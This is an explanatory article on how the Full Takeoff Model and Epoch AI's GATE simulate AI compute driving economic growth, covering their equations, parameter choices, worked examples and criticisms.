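# Calibration, sensitivity and criticism of simulations that link AI computing power to economic growth

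## What is a simulation that links computing power to world output?

A simulation that links computing power to world output is a computer model of the world economy in which the amount of computation available to artificial intelligence (AI) helps determine how much the economy produces. Economists have simulated growth for decades with equations for machines, workers and technology. The newer models add equations for how spending produces computer chips, how chips produce AI systems, and how those systems do work that people would otherwise do. Their main result is a projection over time of gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. The two best known are the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson released in 2023, and GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025. Both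 can project growth far faster than any on record.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts when someone invests in compute, the chips and data centres that carry out calculations. Modellers measure compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single piece of arithmetic. AI uses compute in two ways: training creates an AI model, and inference runs the finished model to do work. In both simulations, more training compute yields AI that can do more kinds of task, and more inference compute puts more copies of it to work. Modellers express those copies as digital workers, the number of human workers that AI systems running on a given amount of compute could replace on a task. As digital workers join human ones, output rises, and part of the gain goes into more compute. In its GATE documentation, Epoch AI calls this an automation feedback loop.

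Some of the investment goes into research instead. Better chips give more FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Modellers multiply the number of operations by the efficiency of the algorithms that use them to get a measure called effective compute. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The effective compute in a training run is therefore the product of the money spent, the FLOP per dollar and the efficiency of the software. If all three double, effective compute rises eightfold.

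The loop's effect on growth depends on how much output the economy gains from extra digital workers. The models calculate this with equations from growth economics.

### Production functions, shares and substitution

A production function is an equation that gives an economy's output for any quantity of its inputs. The textbook version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (such as machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Suppose that α is one third, and that 100 workers with 300 units of capital produce 100 units of output a year. Doubling both the workers and the capital doubles output to 200, a property called constant returns to scale. Capital alone has diminishing returns. Doubling it raises output only to 126, and doubling it again only to 159, because there are too few workers for the new machines.

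In a competitive market, the exponents also give the factor shares, the fractions of total income that go to each input. In this example, a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. Davidson puts the labour share at about half of a world output of roughly $100 trillion, which indicates how much money is at stake if AI can do the work.

AI takes over some kinds of work before others, so both models split work into tasks and combine them with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The paper that introduced Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), numbers the tasks continuously from 0 to 1 and adds them up like this:

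T = ( ∫ T_i^ρ di )^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of task i done by people and digital workers together, and the total, T, replaces labour in the production function. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task replaces another, as the percentage by which the mix of tasks shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. The equation expresses this property through the substitution parameter, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a lack of another, but when σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the tasks are complements, so the scarce ones limit the total. GATE allows only negative values of ρ.

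A small case shows what the parameter does. Take two kinds of work of equal weight, say legal drafting and plumbing, and set σ at 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. If AI multiplies the drafting by ten and the plumbing stays as it was, the total rises by a factor of 1.8. Even unlimited drafting would only double it. GATE's default is a milder ρ of −0.65, as two members of its team, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report, and at that value the ceiling is 2.9 times the starting total. (In both cases no lawyer retrains as a plumber. If some did, the ceiling would be higher.)

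Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call a production function with σ below 1 a "weak link" function. Factor shares also change in such an economy, because automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the work that still needs humans takes up more of the economy. In one of their simulations, AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, indefinitely, and labour still ends up with around two thirds of all income.

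### Research that gets harder

For progress in chips and algorithms, both models use semi-endogenous growth theory, in which new ideas come from research and get harder to find as they accumulate. GATE's rule for the efficiency of AI software, S, is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

I is spending on software research and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ sets how much a bigger budget speeds up research in a given year, since doubling spending may not double the findings. A rule of the same form describes chip efficiency.

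Suppose φ and λ both equal 1 and a fixed budget raises S from 1 to 2 in a year. The same budget raises S to 3 in the second year and to 4 in the third, so annual growth in S falls from 100% to 50% and then to 33%. The budget must grow as fast as S to keep that growth rate constant.

There is decent evidence for a rule of this kind in the wider economy. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while the growth rate of income per person has held steady. He put the probability that semi-endogenous models explain the modern period of exponential growth at about 75%. These models are called semi-endogenous because research happens inside the model, while the growth of the research workforce comes from population growth, which the model takes as given. On that view, economic growth should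 slow this century as population growth slows, unless something other than people can supply the research effort.

### Workers that an economy can build

Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because an economy can set aside some of its output to build machines. Human labour used to be accumulable because more food meant more surviving children. Since about 1880, however, fertility in developed countries has fallen as incomes have risen, so extra output no longer leads to more workers.

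Suppose the earlier economy, with 100 workers, 300 units of capital and an output of 100, invests a quarter of its output each year and loses 5% of its capital to wear. In the first year it builds 25 units and loses 15, so its capital grows by about 3%. Output grows more slowly than capital, while wear grows at the same rate as capital. Growth stops when capital reaches about 645 and output 129, because investment and wear are then both about 32 units a year. All the investment goes into replacing worn-out capital, and output stays at that level unless the economy gains workers or better technology.

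Suppose the same economy can also buy digital workers that do everything a human worker does, at a price of 1 unit of output each, about what one worker produces in a year. It can then double its capital and workforce together, which doubles output under constant returns, so diminishing returns to capital no longer stop growth. Output is highest when a third of the total stock is capital and two thirds is digital workers, and each unit of stock then yields about 0.37 units of output a year. Investing a quarter of that output adds roughly 9% to the stock each year, while wear removes 5%. Once digital workers far outnumber human ones, the economy therefore grows at about 4% a year indefinitely.

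Growth then depends heavily on the price of a digital worker. At a tenth of the price, each unit of stock yields 1.7 units of output, and growth is about 38% a year. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes 5% annual depreciation, and chips go out of date faster than that. With 30% depreciation, growth would still be about 13% at the lower price, but at the original price investment would not cover replacement. The example also assumes that digital workers can do every task, which is the most favourable case.

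Aghion and colleagues give the general form. Once machines can do all tasks, output is A × K and grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of technology, s the share of output invested and δ the rate at which capital wears out. The calculations above use this formula with g set to zero. GATE also holds general technology constant, so AI raises output only by adding to the labour supply, and the GATE paper describes labour as gradually becoming accumulable. Growth can still speed up in GATE because research keeps lowering the cost of a digital worker.

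A stronger version of the argument relies on ideas being non-rival, meaning that one factory's use of a design does not stop another factory from using it. Doubling the factories and workers doubles output without any new ideas, so doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. If AI can also do the research, every important input can be accumulated, and there are increasing returns to all of them together. Aghion and colleagues show that fully automated research can mathematically carry output to infinity in a finite time, which is a sign that some limit is missing from the equations. GATE's developers left this mechanism out partly because unbounded growth is hard to handle in a model of its type, and they accept that the omission may make their estimates too conservative.

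### Explosive growth

Davidson's 2021 report defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year on average since 1900, a rate at which it doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, it would double every two or three years, according to the accompanying post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021). Over 25 years, an economy growing at 30% becomes about 700 times larger, compared with about twice as large at 3%.

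Growth like that has never happened. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century peaked at around 12% a year, while they were catching up with richer ones. At the technological frontier, income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. The survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI, and they rated their expertise on the question at about 6 out of 10.

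Over the longer record, world growth accelerated. It first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold increase took much less time than the first. A curve that David Roodman fitted to this history reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson does not trust the extrapolation because it relies on a feedback loop that no longer holds, in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. When birth rates fell, higher output stopped leading to more people, and growth stopped accelerating. Davidson argues that AI systems could take the place of the missing people and make growth explosive.

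The historical support for Davidson's argument is open to dispute. The ancient figures are very uncertain, and many economists explain the same record by a single jump around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect another. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible.

### Where the two models came from

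The economics in both simulations goes back to work on automation that barely covered computer chips. Aghion and colleagues treated AI as the latest stage of a process that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine, and worked out what happens to growth as machines take over one task after another. They referred readers to William Nordhaus for the economics of a "singularity", a point at which growth explodes. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, contrasts that possibility with the worry, going back to Malthus, that growth will gradually end.

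The other source is a forecast of AI itself, Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow at around 20 to 30% a year. According to Epoch AI's summary, the method is appealing because, if compute is the main bottleneck, it replaces a vague question about when such systems will arrive with one about a quantity that people can measure and project. In Cotra's framework, AI does not speed up its own arrival by automating research or enlarging the economy, so Davidson added those effects.

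Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know how much time there would be to prepare for advanced AI. He built it mainly to estimate how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His median answer was about three years. The model also outputs GWP. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents it as a combination of Cotra's framework with automation models like that of Aghion and colleagues, built around three CES production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Epoch AI wrote the code, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own parameters. Using Cotra's assumptions about training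 requirements, Davidson got a median date of 2043 for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than hers. He attributed the gap to larger training budgets, the help that AI gives to its own development, and the use of very large amounts of compute to run AI systems.

Epoch AI developed GATE. Ege Erdil started the project and wrote the early prototype, Tamay Besiroglu coordinated it, and Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economic side. They wanted economists and AI researchers to be able to debate the same set of equations. GATE differs most from Davidson's model in who decides on investment. It has a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who chooses all investment to maximise people's welfare over time and will therefore spend heavily today for automation that is still years away. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE*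 (2025), reported growth of roughly 6 to 60% a year while automation is under way, or 2 to 20 times the recent 3%.

### Conditional projections

A number like that is a conditional projection. It describes what follows if the model's equations and parameter values are right. The 38% growth in the example above assumes a digital worker that can do every task and costs a tenth of a worker's yearly output. The arithmetic cannot show whether anyone will ever build one, so a forecast also requires a judgement about how likely the assumptions are to be right.

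In its documentation, Epoch AI describes GATE's results as "conditional forecasts", says they are not its own forecasts, and recommends the model for studying broad patterns because its exact figures are much less reliable. Some results may be numerical errors, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange one to change the parameters slightly and check whether it persists. With its default settings, GATE gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely in an article defending the model.

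Davidson came closer to forecasting. He ran his model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought reasonable, then used his own judgement to adjust the results for things the model leaves out, such as delays in putting AI to use. The simulated transition took 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 years at the 90th, while his own stated range was 0.3 to 20 years. He published both ranges, so readers can see how much his adjustments changed the result.

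Despite GATE's disclaimer, Potlogea and Ho, who worked on it, think its results should affect people's opinions. They argue that fast growth appeared in so many of their simulations, including those with extra obstacles switched on, that it is hard to justify being highly confident that explosive growth is impossible. This argument can hold even if the numbers are wrong, but only if the model's structure is roughly right, which a conditional projection assumes.

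## How does the Full Takeoff Model turn compute into growth?

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model around one quantity, the effective compute in the world's largest AI training run. In each short time step of the simulation, a fixed rule converts that quantity into the share of tasks that AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output and speeds up research, so the next step starts with a larger training run.

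The starting values are from 2022. The largest known training run at the time, for Google's PaLM language model, had used 2–3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Davidson estimated the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year.

### From training compute to automated tasks

Davidson divides cognitive work into tasks and weights each one by what people earned for doing it in 2020. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he counts as cognitive any part of a job that a person does with the brain or could do remotely. A plumber's decision about how to fix a leak is a cognitive task, but the physical repair is not. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use AI for it and could do so within a year.

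*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post explaining the forecast, paraphrases the 20% milestone as AI that can do 20% of all human jobs. That is a little misleading, because AI could do 20% of the tasks in the economy without being able to do any job completely.

In the central scenario, AI that takes 10^32 FLOP to train can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI that takes 10^36 can do all of them. Both figures assume 2020 algorithms, so better software can bring AI closer to these thresholds without any new chips. The difference between the two figures, called the FLOP gap, is four orders of magnitude in this scenario. Davidson adapted the upper figure from Cotra's estimates. He chose the gap by weighing several kinds of weak evidence, and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude. He also concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting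 point.

If the requirement for full automation stays at 10^36, a wider gap means that AI starts doing useful work after a smaller training run. The transition then takes longer but ends earlier, because partly capable AI has more time to help with research. Davidson also set slightly lower requirements for tasks in chip and software research than for tasks elsewhere. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may already have automated about 40% of those in research.

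### Having enough chips to run the AI

An AI system that can write any email replaces hardly anyone if the world has only enough chips to run one copy. Davidson therefore counts a task as automated only when AI can do more of it than people did before. In his example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to write more than a billion of similar quality. Beyond roughly that point, it makes economic sense for people to spend all their time on tasks that AI cannot do yet.

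This condition rarely delays automation in the simulations, because training takes so much more computation than running. Davidson's best guess is that one digital worker needs 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. A training run of 10^36 FLOP that lasts four months, or about 10 million seconds, requires chips that perform 10^29 FLOP per second. Once training ends, those chips could run about 10 trillion digital workers, the same total Davidson gives. If full automation needed a much smaller training run, there would be fewer chips to run the system and the condition would matter more.

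With so much computing power for running AI, developers could also make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment in which having a model write 100 solutions to each maths problem and choose the best improved its results as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimated that longer thinking could cut the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. Adding this tradeoff to the Full Takeoff Model brought his best-guess date for full automation forward by about five years.

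### From automated tasks to output and research

The model uses the same method to calculate how automation affects goods and services, chip research and software research. In Davidson's simplified version, without capital, AI automates a share x of all tasks. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, which then have 1/(1 − x) times as many workers each. AI does at least as much work on each automated task, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x).

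AI can then do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did. How much this helps depends on the substitution parameter, ρ. If the supply of AI were unlimited, output would rise by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating 50% by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. The last tasks to be automated matter far more than the first, because they limit total output until they are automated.

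The full model adds capital, meaning machines and equipment, which does a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Even unlimited AI therefore cannot raise output past a certain level until the economy builds more machines. Davidson's "wild guess" was that AI able to do all cognitive work would raise output about sixfold before reaching that limit, although the figure in his longer *Takeoff speeds report* is about fourfold. For chip research, he guessed that the limit was about 100-fold. In software research, the computing power used for experiments has the role that machines have elsewhere in the model.

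Research output then determines how quickly computation gets cheaper. Davidson assumes that each doubling of cumulative research input produces about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar and about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. The 5.2 figure for chips falls as the technology approaches physical limits. Human and AI contributions multiply, so if companies double their own research effort and AI doubles it again, the total input is four times as large.

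Software has the tighter feedback loop, because better software lets the same chips run more digital researchers. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if the returns are above 1, even with no new chips, because each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the number of digital researchers. If the returns are below 1, progress slows down unless the supply of chips grows. Davidson uses 1.25, just above the threshold, and tested values from 0.8 to 5.

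In the model, AI does not speed up any other kind of research. Davidson fixed the growth rates of general technology and the human workforce in advance, and these rates give economic growth of about 3% a year without AI.

### How the model sets investment

Spending in the model grows at rates that Davidson chose, and nobody in it weighs up whether an investment is worth making. The growth rates rise at what he calls "wake up", when governments, investors and technology companies recognise what AI could be worth. He argued that this would happen because annual AI investment was then in the tens of billions of dollars, while AI short of full automation could, in his view, add tens of trillions to world output. The trigger is AI that can readily automate 6% of tasks, although a footnote in the same summary gives 3%.

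Before wake-up, spending on chip research grows at about 4% a year and spending on software research at about 20%. Afterwards, the following rates and ceilings apply:

| Quantity | Growth rate after wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | 22% a year | 10% of GWP |
| Share of world compute in the largest training run | 75% a year | about 10% |
| Spending on chip research | 17% a year | 3% of GWP |
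| Spending on software research | 25% a year | a fixed share of GWP |

Davidson uses continuously compounded growth rates, so they can be added together. World spending on compute grows at 22% and the largest run's share of it at 75%, so spending on that run grows at 97%, or about 2.6-fold each year. Once the share reaches its ceiling, growth in spending on the run drops back to 22%. The ceilings also limit any single run to about 1% of GWP, but in most simulations AI reaches full automation before spending gets that high.

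Davidson gives some of these values inconsistently. In his summary, he caps chip research at 1% of GWP. He also assumes the largest run's share triples every year, a continuous rate of 110%, but states the rate as 72%.

He described the numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For growth in world spending on compute, he looked at revenue growth at the chip manufacturer TSMC, munitions production during the Second World War and how long it takes to build a chip factory. These suggested ranges of 15 to 30%, 20 to 30% and 10 to 25%, and 22% is the average of their midpoints. None of these cases involved an industry as complicated as chipmaking trying to expand as fast as it could, so the true rates could easily be very different. For the 10% ceiling, he started from the roughly 60% of output that goes to wages, reasoning that AI might one day earn a similar share,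 and cut it to allow for other costs and physical bottlenecks.

Extra spending takes longer to speed up some parts of the chain than others. Progress in chips depends on cumulative research, so decades of past spending dilute any new surge. If annual spending growth jumped from 5% to 17%, the growth rate of cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach 10%. FLOP per dollar would therefore keep doubling about every three years at first, though it would eventually double in less than a year if the faster spending growth continued. Davidson worried that this was too cautious, because spending might also make a one-time jump when people noticed AI's value.

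### The central scenario

Davidson reached his central estimate in stages. Without any help from AI, rising investment increases the effective compute in the largest run by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. This slows to about 0.4 once the run can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. If the larger share covers one of the four orders of magnitude in the FLOP gap, the other three take about eight years at 0.4 a year. Running the Full Takeoff Model with automation switched off raises the estimate to about 12 years, because the model includes delays that the simple calculation leaves out.

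With automation switched on, getting from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes about five years. Davidson explains the speed-up with a toy model in which the unautomated share of tasks falls from 1 to 0. Without AI's help, the share falls at a constant speed, so the last 80% takes 0.8 units of time. With AI's help, the speed at any moment is 1 divided by the unautomated share, which is the minimum gain from automation described above. The last 80% then takes 0.32 units, so it happens 2.5 times as fast. Dividing 12 years by 2.5 gives 4.8 years, close to the full simulation's five.

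In this scenario, AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2044, which puts the 20% milestone around 2039. The median from Davidson's random draws is shorter, at three years, partly because the draws tended to have a smaller FLOP gap and partly because in some of them research was much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

Davidson published the path of GWP for these random draws. The table shows his median doubling times at several points before full automation, with the equivalent annual growth rates of GWP added:

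| Years before full automation | GWP doubling time (years) | GWP growth per year | FLOP per dollar doubling time (years) | Software doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 9% | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 169% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Ten years before full automation, the world economy is still growing at about its recent rate. Growth then rises to 9%, faster than in any recent year, and becomes explosive about two years before full automation, while people still do some of the cognitive work. These figures are medians, each taken from a separate ranking of the simulations, so no single run has to follow this path. Davidson thought the growth rates for gross world product were too high, because companies in the model put new AI to use immediately.

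Davidson also expressed this expectation in terms of how long world output takes to double. Since 1913, each doubling has taken more than half as long as the one before. His best guess was that a couple of doublings during the transition would each take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and that each later doubling would take slightly more than half as long.

### Missing tasks and delays

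The model includes some delays in the supply of chips. Research on a better chip takes time to reach production, because manufacturers may have to upgrade their factories or build new ones, and the chips already in use limit how quickly the total stock grows. The model leaves out the time companies need to adopt AI, the time workers need to move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones, and any delays caused by regulation. Davidson expected adoption to be quicker in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer rules and do not have to win over customers. If he is right, leaving out these delays distorts the GWP figures more than the pace of AI progress.

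Full automation in the model covers only cognitive tasks, not physical work such as plumbing. The list of tasks is fixed, although real economies keep inventing new ones, and Davidson noted that AI would probably add more. He also left out the work of collecting data and building environments in which to train AI, which could delay progress if these take a long time to produce. The model assumes that extra spending on compute buys more chips, but a rush of buyers would partly raise the price instead.

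In the model, AI ability improves without sudden jumps. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance that AI near human-level ability would make a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. When he adjusted for factors the model leaves out, the transition became about 30% longer in general, but the chance that it would take less than a year rose by about ten percentage points.

### Later versions

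Davidson published the parameter values above in 2023. Epoch AI announced that year that it was still developing the model and researching extensions. A reader who later reviewed Davidson's Alignment Forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called it "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

Epoch AI's *GATE*, from March 2025, is a separate model from Davidson's. His model assumes that investment grows at preset rates regardless of its return, an assumption he called "hacky". *GATE* replaces this assumption with a social planner.

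## How does GATE decide how much compute to build and how to use it?

Every year from 2025, GATE's social planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital (such as buildings and machines), compute, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the world's effective compute between training AI and running it.

Three modules connect these choices to growth. The AI development module converts spending into effective compute. The automation module converts effective compute into automated tasks and digital workers. The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, people and capital to produce output, which the planner then divides again.

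GATE's tasks include physical as well as cognitive work, so they cover more than the tasks in Davidson's model. In its documentation, Epoch AI takes no position on which tasks AI will automate first. GATE has no separate cost for robots, so a plumber's repair is just a task that needs a certain amount of compute.

### What money buys

GATE measures the world's stock of AI chips by the FLOP they can perform in a year. In 2025, one dollar buys chips that perform 10^18 FLOP a year, and 30% of the stock fails or goes out of date each year.

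Doubling software efficiency doubles effective compute at once because it applies to every existing chip, whereas better hardware improves only new chips. If the planner spends just enough to replace the 30% of chips that wear out each year, and new chips become twice as efficient, the same spending adds 60% to the stock while wear removes 30%. The stock therefore grows by only 30% in the first year. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it was critical to capture this difference and that no earlier model had done so.

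In GATE, software and chips improve more slowly as they approach their limits. The model multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by the remaining fraction of the distance to its maximum, measured in orders of magnitude. The default maximum is 10,000 times the 2025 level, so software that is 100 times more efficient than in 2025 has covered half the distance and improves half as fast as it would without a limit. Chips follow the same rule with a higher maximum. GATE also limits total computation, because chips give off heat that the planet has to absorb.

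The strongest brake on spending is the adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding quickly when factories and suppliers cannot keep up. For compute, the *GATE* paper gives this formula:

total cost = (V / (χ × a)) × ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1)

V is the value of the existing chips at current prices, and x is the number of new chips as a fraction of the existing stock. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise, and a is roughly the number of years the industry needs to expand without strain. The defaults are 4 and 2, which give these costs:

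| New chips in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost compared with the normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% (replaces worn-out chips) | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

For very large purchases, the planner has to spend about 16 times as much to get twice as many chips. The planner therefore has a reason to start buying early and spread the purchases over many years.

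Adjustment costs are much lower for ordinary capital. Adding as much capital in a year as already exists costs only 1.5 times the normal price. Epoch AI says that a planner who spends an amount equal to the existing stock would lose about 70% of the money to adjustment costs. Its formula gives a loss of about 27%, so 70% seems to be the share that becomes new capital.

### Training AI or running it

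GATE treats training as one continuous run that gets bigger each year. Real developers train many separate models, but the simplification matters little when training compute grows quickly. For example, if the compute added triples every year, the latest year accounts for about two thirds of the total.

The size of this run determines which tasks AI can do, but extra inference can partly make up for a smaller run. GATE calculates AI's capability as:

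capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the compute in the largest training run, ι is the factor by which AI increases the inference it uses on a task, and m is the slope of the tradeoff between training and inference. With a slope of 2, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and given 100 times as much inference can match a model trained with 10^31 FLOP, because the square root of 100 is 10. GATE's default maximum for ι is 100,000, which at that slope is worth about 316 times as much training. The planner can use the extra inference only on hard tasks, so easy tasks don't require more compute.

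At the start of a simulation with default settings, AI can do about 10% of tasks. That share begins to rise when capability reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP, and each further factor of ten makes roughly another 15% of tasks automatable until the share reaches 100% at 10^36.5, the full-automation training requirement. If the planner uses the maximum inference, a training run of about 10^28 FLOP is enough to begin automating new tasks, though that is about 200 times the size of the training run at the start of the simulation.

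Once AI can do a task, the amount of inference compute that the planner gives it sets the number of digital workers:

N_i = C_i / R_i

N_i is the number of digital workers on task i, C_i is the effective compute spent running AI on that task in a year, and R_i is the compute needed to match one person for a year. GATE calculates R_i as:

R_i = max(1, B_i / C_T)^m × 10^(15 + 9i)

The last part is the minimum compute needed to run a digital worker, which rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task (i = 0) to 10^24 for the hardest (i = 1). B_i is the amount of training that would let AI do the task without extra inference. If the largest training run is smaller than B_i, each digital worker needs more compute to run.

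On a task halfway along the scale, each digital worker needs at least about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a year. GATE starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for all inference, which would run about 300 million digital workers on that task. If the largest training run were only a tenth of the size the task requires, each worker would need 100 times as much compute, and the same inference compute would run 3 million. On the hardest task, it would run 10,000 workers even with enough training.

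Each year, the planner weighs training AI against running it. Compute used for training can't be used to run AI now, but it lets AI do new tasks later and do the hardest of its current tasks with less compute. Training is a fixed cost because a developer can make any number of copies of a trained model, so a larger training run is most worthwhile when the planner expects to run many digital workers.

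Golub wanted a clearer justification for GATE's assumption that more training makes AI cheaper to run. He pointed out that this seems to conflict with how companies set prices, since they generally charge the most per unit of text for their largest models. Both could be true if a larger model solves a problem in fewer steps, which is how he interpreted the assumption. GATE also runs every automated task on the largest model, although a small one might do easy tasks more cheaply. Its developers expected this to make very little difference.

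Golub's only real disagreement was with the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. A digital worker is a running copy of a program that its owner can switch on or off, so in his view the economy accumulates chips and algorithms instead. The equations would be the same under either description, but his makes it clearer that growth in GATE depends on physical investment and research.

### Producing output

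GATE then combines labour and capital:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

This is the Cobb-Douglas function with two changes. T, the CES total of all tasks, replaces labour, and F stands for anything that cannot be expanded, such as land.

By default, α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so land has no effect unless the user changes μ. With these values, doubling T raises output by 57%, and doubling both T and K doubles it. If μ were 0.1, doubling both would raise output by only 87%, and growth would get harder as the economy expanded.

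### What the planner maximises

The planner tries to maximise the total of this quantity over all future years:

e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, and g is population growth, 0.25% a year by default. The discount rate, β, makes future consumption count for less and is 5% a year by default. η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, doubling a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth 37% as much to them.

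Both parameters discourage investment. Spending on compute means consuming less now to consume more later, when people will probably be much richer and value the extra consumption less. GATE already accounts for this disadvantage when it recommends enormous investment.

No one can solve the problem with algebra, so the program uses gradient descent. It starts with a guess at the planner's choices in every year and calculates the total value of consumption. It then changes the choices slightly in the direction that raises the total, and repeats this until it reaches a limit on the number of steps or further changes make almost no difference. The planner has five free choices each year. Four are shares of output, because there are five shares and they must add up to 100%. The other is the split of compute between training and inference.

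The program normally finds 800 numbers to optimise over 160 years, then reports only the first 80 years. If it stopped at year 80, the planner would have no reason to invest just before the end, because no one would benefit afterwards. GATE's developers tried horizons longer than 160 years and found negligible differences. Formulas determine the remaining details, such as spreading people evenly over the tasks that AI cannot do.

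Gradient descent can get stuck at a local optimum, a plan that beats all similar plans but is worse than a very different one. An appendix to the *GATE* paper still contains a drafting note suggesting that the developers add an explanation of how they avoid this, but no explanation follows. Local optima may be one source of the numerical errors that Epoch AI warns users about.

The method also gives the planner perfect foresight, so in 2025 the planner already knows how much compute every task will require. After full automation, the planner stops training AI because abilities beyond those of people have no value in GATE. Epoch AI warns that the model is likely to make poor predictions from about that point on.

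### A planner in place of a market

In reality, companies, lenders and governments make these decisions, and none of them controls the whole economy. GATE's developers used a planner partly to avoid guessing how competitive the markets for AI, chips and research will be. They think the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if those markets are competitive.

Economic theory partly supports this. Golub pointed out that if people can trade everything that matters, including protection against risks, a competitive market reaches the same result as the planner except in research, where other companies can use the results without paying. That exception would disappear if patents and similar rights gave inventors the full value of their ideas.

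GATE's developers accept that the planner's research spending could substantially bias their results upwards. Golub noted two complications. Companies that race to win a monopoly may spend too much, and AI research could do harm that companies do not pay for, such as making biological weapons easier to build. A planner who counted those harms might choose to go more slowly than the market, but GATE's planner counts only consumption.

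The program also gives no wages, prices or interest rates. It cannot show how the gains from AI would be split between workers and the owners of computers, because one representative household receives everything. Economists can often work out prices from a planner's solution by calculating how much one more worker or machine would add to output. Those prices would match actual prices only if markets behaved as the planner does.

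The lack of prices also makes the model harder to test. Interest rates and share prices depend on what investors expect, so a market version of GATE could be tested against them long before AI automated most work. The developers recognise this advantage and propose market versions as future work. For now, they describe the planner as a benchmark and say users can switch on add-ons to bring it closer to a real economy. Golub thought a planner was a reasonable place to start but urged the developers to add taxes and subsidies, which he considered an easy extension.

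### The three add-ons

The *research wedge* accounts for benefits that spill over to other companies. A developer pays the whole cost of finding a better algorithm, but rivals may copy it, so companies do less research than a planner would. GATE represents this by dividing the research budget by a number, ξ, when the planner calculates what research will achieve. The planner commits to a full plan based on that calculation and never corrects it, even when research goes better than expected.

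Epoch AI describes the wedge in two conflicting ways. According to the paper's appendix, only the planner's expectations are too low, and the simulation then applies the true research equations to the plan. According to the documentation, the wedge also lowers the real returns to research.

Potlogea and Ho set the wedge, ξ, to 10. The research equation raises the budget to the power λ, which is 0.14 by default. If the code divides the budget by 10 before applying that power, the planner expects research to progress only about 28% more slowly, so a wedge of 10 does not mean that companies capture only a tenth of the benefits.

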